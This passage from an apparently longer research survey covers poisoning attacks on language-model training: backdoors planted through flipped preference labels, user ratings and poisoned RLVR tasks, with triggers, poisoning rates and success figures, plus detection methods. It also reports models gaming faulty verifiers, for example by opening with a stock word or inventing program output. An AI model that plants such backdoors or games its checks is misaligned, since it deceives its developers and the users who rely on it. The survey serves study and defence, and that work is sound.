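A trigger can be something that occurs naturally in prompts, such as an angry tone. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) targeted requests for help with violence from people who write angrily. They poisoned 1 per cent of the preference data, using either one fixed rare trigger or 100 varied expressions of anger, then tested the models on angry wording that was not in the training data. Under DPO, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 48 per cent of these requests after training with the fixed trigger and 72 per cent after training with the varied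 ones. The rate on ordinary prompts was about 24 per cent in both cases, so the varied triggers worked better on the targeted requests without producing more harmful responses elsewhere.

### What ordinary users can change

Hillel and colleagues tested whether chatbot users could change what a model asserts when all they can do is rate its responses. Most of their results are for the open model Zephyr-7B-beta, and they cross-checked them on Qwen 2.5-7B. They trained with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad, such as those users rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The standard training set had 2,000 records, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of general feedback.

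They first measured an upper bound, the effect that someone with privileged access could achieve by writing the responses as well as the ratings, which ordinary users cannot do. With 200 such records, the model chose the false statement in 97 per cent of multiple-choice tests and repeated it in 93 per cent of answers to open-ended questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. Preference training can therefore change the facts a model asserts as well as its style.

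An ordinary user has to get the model to produce the false statement, using prompts like those described in the previous section. Hillel and colleagues rated the false statements up and the true ones down. They wanted prompts that produced true and false statements about equally often, because a model that always gave the false statement would have little left to learn from the reward.

In one experiment, the false statements described an animal that does not exist. Before training, the model chose the false statement in 5 per cent of multiple-choice tests. After training on 200 poisoned records, it did so in 51 per cent, or 65 per cent if the attacker's prompts also contained the question other people would later ask. The test prompts contained none of the attacker's instructions, so the effect carried over to questions another user might ask. The model's general knowledge again stayed about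 the same.

The result was very different when Hillel and colleagues asked an open-ended question about what the animal was. The model answered from what it had known before training, even with 2,000 poisoned records in a set of 5,000. With 5,000 poisoned records in a set of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16 per cent of the time. The attacker with privileged access had reached 93 per cent with 200 records.

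In a multiple-choice test, the model sees the false statement and compares it with one alternative, whereas in an open-ended answer it has to choose the false statement over everything else it might write. The two kinds of attacker also trained the model on different prompts. The user rated the model's responses to unusual instructions, and much of what the model learned may have been specific to those instructions.

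Results for false financial news followed the same pattern. The model chose the false headline in 34 per cent of multiple-choice tests before training and 80.7 per cent after training on 200 poisoned records. Hillel and colleagues attribute the high initial rate to small models' tendency to invent answers to ambiguous questions about markets.

The exception was insecure code, where the aim was to make the model write programs that skip a check on the identity of the server they contact. After training on 200 poisoned records, the model chose the insecure version in 53 per cent of multiple-choice tests and wrote it in 60 per cent of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to replace what it has learned with a new claim. If so, user feedback is more dangerous where a model already has a bad tendency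 that ratings can strengthen.

As the previous section described, 100 poisoned records mixed with 10,000 clean ones still had a large effect in multiple-choice tests on the false news. Hillel and colleagues propose that the clean records fail to cancel the attack because they change the model in directions almost unrelated to it.

This may depend on where the clean records come from. The experiment's clean records were general feedback that presumably contained little about the events in the false headlines. In a popular service, other users might ask about the same events and upvote the true answer. The poisoned records also still made up about 1 per cent of the data. Among a million ratings, 100 poisoned ones would be 0.01 per cent, far below any share in the experiment.

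The training method also made a large difference. When Hillel and colleagues used DPO on the same data about the invented animal, they measured an effect of 11 per cent in multiple-choice tests, relative to the model before training, and 5 per cent in open-ended answers. They call this comparable to KTO, but KTO produced a much larger effect in multiple-choice tests, 51 to 65 per cent.

### Poison in successive training stages

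Preference training starts from a model already shaped by earlier data, which may also be poisoned. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues with PPO, a backdoor survived only when both the supervised examples and the reward model's labels were poisoned. They also measured how the two sources combine under DPO. The supervised stage used 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. They replaced some of these refusals with harmful answers to prompts containing a trigger. Replacing 2 per cent of the refusals, or 90 examples, made models comply with over 90 per cent of requests with the trigger, and almost none without it, before preference training.

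The results below are for Qwen3 1.7B after DPO. Sanderson and colleagues give percentages. The record counts assume that they used all of the harmlessness data, which has 42,537 pairs according to Pathmanathan and colleagues.

| Refusals poisoned | DPO labels flipped | Total records | Triggered requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | None | 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (638) | 638 | 92.8% |
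| 0.5% (about 22) | 1% (425) | about 448 | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (213) | 303 | 60.8% |

Clean DPO removed the backdoor when only the refusals were poisoned, even at a poisoning rate of 4 per cent. Yet about 22 poisoned refusals made the later attack easier and more effective. A developer who tested only the supervised data, by training on it and then applying clean DPO, would have found no sign of the problem.

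Sanderson and colleagues add the two percentages and treat the sum as the attacker's budget. By that measure, the last attack in the table is larger than the third (2.5 against 1.5 per cent) but less effective. However, 1 per cent of the preference pairs is nearly ten times as many records as 1 per cent of the refusals. The last attack poisons fewer records than the third, so its weaker result is less surprising.

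In all these attacks, both stages used the same trigger, as they would if one attacker controlled both or two attackers cooperated. Sanderson and colleagues also tried two independent attackers with different triggers on Llama-3 8B. After DPO, each trigger made responses more harmful, and using both together had much the same effect as using the DPO trigger alone. After PPO, the trigger from the supervised stage had no measurable effect, and the one from the reward model had almost none. These attackers poisoned 1 per cent of the refusals and 3 per cent of the reward model's labels, less than in the main PPO attack with a shared trigger, which may explain part of the difference.

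### A learned preference that rarely shows

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoned a larger share of DPO data but changed model behaviour much less. They tried to make models speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up, even if the user had not asked for an opinion. In the poisoned pairs, a tenth of the total, the preferred response took a negative view of AI and the rejected one gave similar information without that view. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B once each.

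| Measure, before and after DPO | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs in which the model gave the negative response a higher probability | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1.3% → 99.6% |
| New prompts about AI that drew a negative response | 1% → 30% | 1% → 7% |
| Helpfulness score on ordinary prompts | 39.4 → 40.4 | 58.2 → 76.5 |

Both models learned to rank the poisoned pairs as the attacker wanted, but they rarely wrote negative responses themselves. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO compares two responses and does not directly make the preferred one likely. Suppose training moves a negative response's log-probability from −105 to −108 and the neutral one's from −100 to −115. The model now ranks the negative response well above the neutral one, even though the negative response is about 20 times less likely than before. Most of the probability that both responses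 lost goes to other responses, which may not be negative.

Part of the gap may also come from memorisation, because the figures of 98.7 and 99.6 per cent are for pairs the models had trained on, whereas the prompts in the second row were new. A test on new pairs would show whether the preference generalised beyond the training data.

DPO did produce the intended behaviour in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, where flipping 2 per cent of the labels was enough. A likely reason is that the rejected responses were refusals, and when training makes refusals rare, most of the remaining responses comply with the request. When the rejected response is a neutral answer about AI, many other neutral answers remain. Sanderson and colleagues also used a fixed phrase as the trigger, which is easier to recognise than a topic.

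When Wu and colleagues instead poisoned 2 to 10 per cent of the data for supervised training, which makes the written response itself more likely, models showed the attacker's behaviour on 82 to 100 per cent of new inputs containing the trigger. The comparison is only rough, because these tests used other models and, in most cases, a different target behaviour.

### Measured costs and the bounds

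Nika and colleagues did not test their bounds experimentally, and none of the experiments measured the quantities needed to calculate predictions from them, such as the distance in parameters between the target and reference models. The bounds and experiments can therefore be compared only on the direction of each effect. The formulas imply that poisoning requires less poisoned data when β is smaller, which Pathmanathan and colleagues observed under DPO. They also imply that an attack requires more when genuine labels contradict it, which fits the large shares of poisoned data that attacks without a trigger required.

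Predictions and test results agree less well on whether RLHF or DPO is easier to poison. Nika and colleagues expect DPO to resist poisoning better than RLHF when the target is far from the reference model. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests, however, flipped labels alone planted a backdoor through DPO but not through PPO. Dutta and colleagues also found DPO somewhat easier to poison. On Gemma-2B, with 1 per cent of the data poisoned, their attack drew harmful responses to 62 per cent of angry requests after DPO and 57 per cent after PPO.

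The theorem assumes that policy training finds the best policy for its reward model. PPO may not find that policy when the model being trained rarely samples the rewarded behaviour. Dutta and colleagues also put poisoned data into the supervised stage, which may be why their attack worked under PPO with so little poison.

Kusaka and colleagues' prediction held up better, since the reduction in flips grew with the number of pairs per feature. But their theory predicts an identical reward model with fewer flips, and most of the trained models showed a weaker effect. Rounding fractional changes to whole labels and letting the features change during training are two possible causes.

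Kusaka, Hillel, Sanderson, Wu, Dutta, Pathmanathan and their colleagues trained only open models, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. Hillel and colleagues also tried their prompts on GPT-5 and could get it to produce the false statement, but they did not train it, and they note that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not examine. The results do not show a consistent effect of model size. Sanderson and colleagues' smallest model resisted the combined attack under PPO while the larger ones did not, and Dutta and colleagues' attack worked better on Llama-3.1-8B than on models with 1.3 and 2 billion parameters. In Wu and colleagues' tests, however, the larger model picked up less of the behaviour.

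## Poisoned tasks and faulty checkers in training on verifiable rewards

Training on verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no preference labels for an attacker to flip, but its rewards can still be wrong if the verifier makes mistakes or someone poisons the tasks. Scattered mistakes mostly slow training down, but even rare mistakes can teach the model a behaviour if they keep rewarding it.

### How verifier errors enter the update

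A verifier can pass a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. Let a be the share of wrong answers that pass and b the share of right answers that fail. If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward for an answer is

a + (1 − a − b)·r

GRPO, the usual training algorithm, subtracts the average reward of all the answers to the same task. If the model solves the task with probability p, that average is a + (1 − a − b)·p in a large group. The subtraction leaves

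(1 − a − b)·(r − p)

The constant a cancels, and the errors multiply the useful signal by J = 1 − a − b, known as Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

If a verifier accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 20 per cent of right ones (b = 0.2), right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so J is 0.7. If the model solves a task a quarter of the time, the group average is 0.275. On average, a right answer then scores 0.525 above the group average and a wrong one 0.175 below it. With a perfect verifier, these gaps would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the errors reduce both to 70 per cent of their full size.

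GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that the errors change this too. In this example, the division hardly matters, because the gap between right and wrong answers shrinks to 68 per cent of its proper size instead of 70. On a task that the model solves only 1 per cent of the time, however, the gap shrinks to 23 per cent. With a perfect verifier, the rare right answer would stand out from a group of zeros, but here false passes outnumber true ones by about twelve to one.

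### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat each task as a small bandit problem, in which the arms are the model's usual ways of answering. In the simplest case there is one right way and one wrong way. If w is the probability of the wrong one, it changes at the rate

−η·(J/s)·w²·(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and s the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues prove that the same holds with many right and wrong ways of answering, provided that updates are small and there is no KL penalty. Errors that leave J positive change how fast the model learns, but not where it ends up.

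To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit test results. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of a separate set of 594 problems at the first attempt. The table gives the averages of five runs after two passes through the training data.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
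| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and lost nearly all its ability when J was only slightly negative. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one. Catching up could also take much longer than J would lead one to expect. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but only to 1/t if there are some. With false negatives, getting from 1 per cent wrong to 0.01 per cent therefore takes 100 times as many updates as reaching 1 per cent did, instead of ten times.

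Two of the verifiers in the table have the same J of 0.3, but the one with false positives did more damage. The division by s can explain this. On a task that the model solves 12.8 per cent of the time, the formula predicts learning at 52 per cent of normal speed with the false negatives and 23 per cent with the false positives. Even when a verifier misses most right answers, the ones it passes still provide useful information.

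A KL penalty changes the result of training as well as how long it takes. El Mansouri and colleagues and Rad and colleagues show that, with a penalty, a noisier verifier leads to lower final accuracy. The log-odds rule for the KL penalty roughly estimates the size of this effect, if one ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A perfect verifier raises the log-odds of a right answer by 1/τ, where τ is the weight of the penalty, and a noisy one raises them by J/τ. With τ at 0.1, a model that starts with 1 per cent of its answers right would reach 99.5 per cent with a perfect verifier and 92 per cent with J at 0.7, and longer training would not close the gap.

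Measured losses from random verifier errors vary widely. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write code and found that error rates of up to 20 per cent lowered performance by no more than about one percentage point, and a rate of 30 per cent by about two. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports that random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used a KL penalty and left out clipping, which limits the size of each update. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the verifier's errors did not cause the whole loss.

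Some models improve even when J is zero. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Clipping may strengthen habits the model already has, or the model may have seen the benchmark before. The formula for J leaves out both effects, so a rising benchmark score does not prove that the verifier works.

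### Why an average J misleads

Suppose a verifier is correct on 99.9 per cent of tasks and reversed on the other 0.1 per cent, where it fails every right answer and passes every wrong one. If the model is equally accurate on both sets of tasks, a and b are each 0.001 overall, and J is 0.998. On the reversed tasks alone, a and b are both 1, and J is −1. A verifier that flipped 0.1 per cent of all results at random would also have an overall J of 0.998, but its J would be the same on every task.

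Accurate rewards on other tasks do not correct the reversed ones, because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same task. On a reversed task, every advantage has the right size but the wrong sign. If ten tasks in a set of 10,000 were reversed, those ten would push the model in the wrong direction on every pass.

The model may still learn to answer those ten tasks correctly, because one network handles all the tasks. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, so that J was −1 on each of them. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5 to 72 per cent on MATH-500, close to the 76 per cent it reached with correct rewards. Nothing distinguished the reversed questions from the others, so what the model learned from the majority presumably carried over to them. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when the rewards were reversed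 for 30 per cent of the questions.

A slice is more dangerous if its tasks have something in common, such as a particular software library. The model could then learn to behave differently whenever that library comes up, and few correct rewards would counteract the false ones. Ten such tasks might be too few to teach this, but the overall J would not show whether the model had learned it.

A data supplier who can only change reference answers usually can't reverse the reward completely. With a false reference answer, every right answer fails, so b is 1 and J is −a, where a is the share of wrong answers that match the false reference. If a tenth match, J is −0.1. If none match, every answer scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. On a yes-or-no question, every wrong answer matches, so J is −1 and the reward is completely reversed.

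The most damaging false reference answer is therefore a mistake that the model already makes often. Gupta and Joshi report a test in which Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own errors. Replacing 10 per cent of the references left the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks 1.5 points lower than training with correct references, and replacing all of them left it 9.8 points lower. The 9.8-point drop is surprisingly small, partly because 16 per cent of the supposed errors turned out to be right.

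### Errors a model can learn to trigger

J can also change during training, because some errors depend on what the model writes. Suppose a verifier passes any response that contains a certain word, and 5 per cent of wrong responses contain it at first. Then a is 0.05 and J is 0.95, so the verifier would seem almost perfect if measured before training. As the model learns to use the word, a rises towards 1 and J falls towards 0.

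Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors of this kind on sums with decimal numbers, where a correct check is always available for comparison. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 updates. With a perfect verifier, the models went from about 20 to 90 per cent correct. Moderate random errors delayed this improvement without greatly changing the final result, as Rad and colleagues would predict.

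When the verifier instead passed every response containing a chosen word, accuracy rose and then stalled if the word was "Certainly", but collapsed if it was "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 and 0.6 per cent respectively, compared with 85.6 per cent with a perfect verifier. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then did the sum properly, while one rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like a program and made up its output.

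To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that responses with a given phrase would have had under a correct verifier. They then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases:

- If a phrase was common and went with worse answers, rewarding it led to collapse.
- If a phrase was common and went with better answers, accuracy stalled below its normal level.
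- If a phrase was rare and went with worse answers, it became rarer and did little harm, since the model seldom produced it and so seldom collected the false reward.

A verifier with fewer errors can also do more damage. In another test, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, and accuracy stalled. When they made it accept near misses on one side only, it passed fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models did worse, especially OLMo. This was probably because the errors now consistently pushed the models in one direction.

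False negatives did much less harm, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer written in English. At first, almost no correct answers passed. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that misled the language detector. Both models then improved at the sums, after a longer delay than with the other errors.

Real verifiers make both kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. If these errors were random, a model could learn from either verifier.

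But language models used as verifiers often have weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit during training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs were a stock opening phrase that the verifier accepted as an answer. In another, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the verifier had passed empty responses. Nobody had planted these weaknesses, but someone who maintained a verifier could plant a similar one that would barely change the error rate measured before training.

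Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Errors that follow a pattern sometimes do no more damage than random ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a public set of short Python problems with about three tests each. These tests pass some wrong programs, and always the same ones. MBPP+, a later project, added about 105 tests per problem.

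Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 problems, one with rewards from the original tests and the other with rewards from the extra ones. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five runs of 400 updates for each set of tests.

The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but were 0.20 points behind on new problems scored with the extra tests. Zhang had decided in advance to count a gap of less than 1.5 points as small, and the upper confidence limit for this gap was 0.75.

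Mistakes in the extra tests do not explain this result. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the extra tests, and found that 48 per cent were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests. These false passes made up 46 per cent of the rewarded programs on problems where a check before training had found leaks, and 2 per cent on the rest. In 12 per cent of the groups in which any program earned a reward, every rewarded program failed the extra tests.

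Even so, the share of rewards that came from false passes did not grow during training. It did not grow in runs of 800 updates with two other models either, although Zhang had too little data on one of them to rule out a moderate rise. The models had already written the same kinds of wrong program before training.

The results probably differ from Egashira and colleagues' because the leaks had little in common. In the arithmetic experiments, one word earned a reward on every task, so a model could learn a single rule and use it everywhere. In MBPP, the mistakes that earned rewards varied from problem to problem. Among 55 wrong programs that earned rewards through the largest persistent leak, no two were the same, and Zhang found no sign of deliberate tricks such as hard-coded test results.

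Although the average gap was small, leaks could still harm performance on particular kinds of problem. On 47 new problems whose original tests leaked, the models trained on the original tests finished 1.60 points behind those trained on the extra ones. In a repeat with a model from the DeepSeek family, however, they finished 1.39 points ahead. Zhang treats this comparison as exploratory, and it remains unclear whether leaks do lasting harm where they occur. It is also unclear whether a more capable model would exploit the leaks, because all the models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

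### Do verifiers remove the problem?

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments on poisoned preference data because they consider it "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". They argue that a rule-based verifier issues the rewards, so an attacker has no outside preference labels to corrupt. They make an exception for decentralised training, where computers outside the developer's control generate some of the responses. Blagoev and colleagues had already shown that attackers can poison GRPO in that setting.

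The protection comes from the verifier, not from GRPO. GRPO only needs scores, which developers can also take from a reward model, as El Mansouri and colleagues did with existing reward models. If people had flipped the labels used to train such a model, the errors would reach the language model through GRPO as well.

Guo and colleagues attacked RLVR by adding 200 tasks, about 2 per cent of the training data, on which the correct reward favoured harmful responses over refusals. They did not change the verifier. The table shows their results for models trained on mathematics. The harmful responses are answers to harmful requests that contained the trigger, and the benchmark scores measure mathematical ability.

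| Model | Harmful responses before training | After clean training | After poisoned training | Benchmark score, clean | Benchmark score, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9 | 38.1 |

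Training on science questions or programming gave similar results: the models responded harmfully to between 60 and 76 per cent of triggered requests. Across all fifteen combinations of model and subject, the poisoned tasks changed the benchmark score by at most 1.4 points and the safety score on requests without the trigger by at most 0.6 points. A developer who checked only those two scores would have had no reason to suspect the data.

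These results don't contradict Sanderson and colleagues, because the two papers study different attacks. Sanderson and colleagues consider an attacker who flips preference labels, which RLVR doesn't use, while Guo and colleagues consider one who supplies tasks, which RLVR needs. The claim of robustness would be wrong only if someone took it to cover every way of poisoning the training data.

The attack also shows that measuring J against a verifier's reference answers cannot reveal this kind of poisoning. Guo and colleagues' verifier made no errors against the reference answers, so its J was 1. But the developer wanted the model to refuse harmful requests. By that standard, the verifier failed the right responses and passed some of the wrong ones, so its J was negative on the poisoned tasks.

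Guo and colleagues also compared RLVR with other ways of planting a backdoor. RLHF was the hardest to poison, which fits Sanderson and colleagues' finding that flipped labels alone had almost no effect after PPO. Supervised training needed the fewest poisoned records, about 50, but its backdoor was narrower. With 200 poisoned records, the supervised backdoor in Qwen2.5-3B worked on 79 per cent of requests like those used to plant it and 39 per cent of requests from other tests of harmful behaviour. With the same number of records, the RLVR backdoor worked on 69 and 82 per cent. Supervised poisoning was also easier to notice, because it lowered the model's safety score on ordinary requests by 8.1 points, against 1.5 for RLVR.

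The RLVR attack has practical weaknesses. Its trigger is a long set of instructions, which a filter could recognise more easily than a short phrase. Guo and colleagues also say the method currently works only for making a model comply with harmful requests in general, not for tasks such as classification.

An attacker may not need access to the tasks or the verifier. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) finds that ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor that someone planted in the model before that training began.

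## Detecting small changes to the reward

Poisoned tasks can leave a model's benchmark scores almost unchanged, so a developer has to examine the rewards, the training records or the model's internals to catch them. For bandits, one test has a proven limit on false alarms. The tools for large models have no such guarantee, and most work much better when the developer already knows which behaviour or prompts to examine.

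### A test for bandit rewards

If nobody interferes, all the rewards from one arm come from the same distribution. An attack that starts while the learner is running breaks this pattern, and Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, use the break to detect it. After each try of an arm, the learner computes a confidence interval for that arm's average reward:

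average reward after N tries ± β(N)

Here β(N) is the error bound that Jun and colleagues' attacker used to estimate the arms. The learner keeps every interval and raises an alarm as soon as the intervals for some arm no longer have a common value.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval for every arm contains that arm's true average. In that case, each arm's intervals all share its true average, so there is no alarm. The chance of any false alarm is therefore at most δ over a run of any length.

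In the earlier two-arm example, where σ is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, suppose the true averages are 0.7 for the better arm and 0.2 for the target. UCB tries each arm once, and Jun and colleagues' attacker leaves those two rewards alone. If the better arm's first reward is 0.7, its first interval runs from 0.39 to 1.01. UCB tries that arm again in round three. To follow the attack's rule, the attacker must change a reward of about 0.7 to −1.75, which moves the interval to between −0.78 and −0.27. This does not overlap the first interval, so the learner raises the alarm in that round. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, Wang and colleagues found that the test usually caught this attack.

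An attacker could make smaller changes, but the first interval limits how far they can lower the better arm's average. Unless there is an alarm, that average after N tries can't fall below the arm's first reward minus β(1) minus β(N). As N grows, this floor rises towards 0.39 in the example, well above the target's 0.2.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a theorem about UCB. Let D be the amount by which the first reward from the arm that the learner tries first exceeds the target's true average, and let C be the contamination. If D is greater than β(1) and there is no alarm in T rounds, then with probability at least 1 − 1/T³ the learner picks the target at most

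max( 3C/(D − β(1)), 81σ²·log T/(D − β(1))², (π²K/(3δ))^(2/5) )

times. Without the test, contamination of about 100 was enough to make UCB pick the target in all but 126 of a million rounds. In the example, an attacker who spends the same amount and avoids an alarm gets at most about 1,600 picks. Controlling nearly every round would take contamination of at least 62,500, and that figure grows in proportion to T.

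Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for epsilon-greedy. Under other conditions, attacks can still succeed without raising an alarm.

The theorem requires the first reward to stand out from the noise, so it does not apply to the news site, where a click is worth only 1 and β(1) is 1.63 with three headlines and σ at 0.5. The test can still be useful there. Suppose the site has shown headline A 500 times, with a click rate of 50 per cent, when an attacker starts erasing clicks and cuts the recorded rate to 10 per cent. The learner would raise the alarm after about 650 more showings. But the test would miss a fault that had been erasing clicks since the first visitor, because it compares an arm only with its own past.

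*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends detection to Markov decision processes. Its test also catches attackers who tamper only intermittently, and the amount of learning it needs is of the best possible order. Like the bandit test, it checks whether the environment departs from fixed rules.

### Rewards that are supposed to change

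Language-model training doesn't provide repeated rewards from a fixed distribution. The model rarely produces exactly the same response twice. Prompts do recur, but the average reward for a prompt should rise as the model learns. If the model solves a task 10 per cent of the time in the first pass through the data and 80 per cent in the last, the test would flag the improvement as a sign of tampering.

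In practice, there would be too few rewards for the test to detect a change. Suppose a data set has 10,000 tasks and, as in the earlier example, each yields 40 rewards. With σ at 0.5 and δ at 0.05, the interval for a task never becomes narrower than ±0.51. Two averages of pass-or-fail rewards can differ by at most 1, so the intervals always overlap. The test would raise no alarm even if an attacker reversed every reward halfway through training.

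Pooling the tasks gives the developer plenty of rewards, but it dilutes a small change. Suppose an attacker shifts a fraction f of the rewards by d, and rewards normally vary with standard deviation s. The overall average moves by f·d, while the random error in an average of n rewards is about s/√n. If the developer wants the shift to be z times the random error, the number of rewards needed is

n ≈ (z·s / (f·d))²

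If f = 0.001, d = 1, s = 0.5 and z = 3, then n = 2.25 million. If the developer knows which slice the attacker chose and looks only at its rewards, f becomes 1 and about three rewards are enough.

The larger number is optimistic. With 2.25 million rewards, the average would cross the developer's threshold only about half the time. Catching the change 95 per cent of the time takes 5.4 million rewards. The formula also assumes that the developer knows what the overall average should be to within much less than 0.001, but the average may rise by several tenths during training for legitimate reasons.

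A developer who doesn't know which slice of prompts has altered rewards can test each slice separately, which takes far fewer rewards than pooling them all. Suppose the prompts fall into 1,000 slices of equal size, and the attacker has altered the rewards in one of them. Running 1,000 tests requires a stricter threshold, with z at about 4.7, to keep the overall chance of a false alarm the same. Each slice then needs about six rewards, for a total of 6,000. The formula is only rough for such small samples, but the total is several hundred times smaller than pooling requires.

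The difficulty is choosing slices so that one of them isolates the attack. Dividing prompts by subject would isolate an attack on one subject, but not a trigger that could appear in a prompt on any subject. The developer also needs to know the correct rewards in each slice, and can get them by checking against trusted labels.

### False alarms when poison is rare

A detector can catch nearly all the poisoned records and still flag mostly clean ones. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for multimodal data (text combined with other material such as images). On average over 19 poisoned data sets, it removed 98.4 per cent of the poisoned records and 5.4 per cent of the clean ones. At those rates, if 1,000 records in a set of a million were poisoned, the filter would remove 984 of them and about 54,000 clean records. That may be acceptable if the developer only deletes the flagged records.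 But fewer than 2 per cent of them would be poisoned, so a flag would be very weak evidence against the annotator or supplier who contributed the record.

Published results often omit false-alarm rates. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against poisoned documents that a language model looks up while answering. Twelve gave no false-alarm rate at the threshold the defence used.

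Many evaluations report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. In one test in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, changing how the poisoned documents were written raised a detector's miss rate from zero to 98.6 per cent, while its AUROC was still 0.953. Most poisoned documents still scored higher than most clean ones, but nearly all scored below the original threshold. With a new threshold that allowed 5 per cent false alarms, the detector missed 32.1 per cent of the poisoned documents.

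### Filtering records before training

Many general-purpose filters flag unusual text, so they can miss poisoned records that look ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors on poisoned supervised data that resembled ordinary examples, and most versions found none of the poisoned records. Flipped preference labels should be even harder for such filters to catch, because flipping a label doesn't change the text.

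Wu and colleagues tested two filters on their poisoned supervised data. One flagged text to which a small language model assigned low probability. With false alarms limited to 5 per cent, it caught 2.8 per cent of the poisoned records based on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with about 5 per cent for picking records at random.

The other filter looked for records that were hard for the model to fit. Its AUROC was between 0 and 0.029 on three data sets, because the poisoned records were almost always easier to fit than the clean ones. Reversing the filter would have separated them nearly perfectly, but a developer would have had to know in advance to reverse it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) finds that poisoning can survive filters applied to the data set.

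*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) removes the K preference pairs with the highest impact on DPO training, or gives them less weight, so the developer doesn't have to decide which labels are false. This should be most useful against an attacker who picks influential pairs, as in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments. The developer still has to choose K without knowing how many labels are false, and some of the most influential pairs will have genuine labels.

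### Looking inside the reward model

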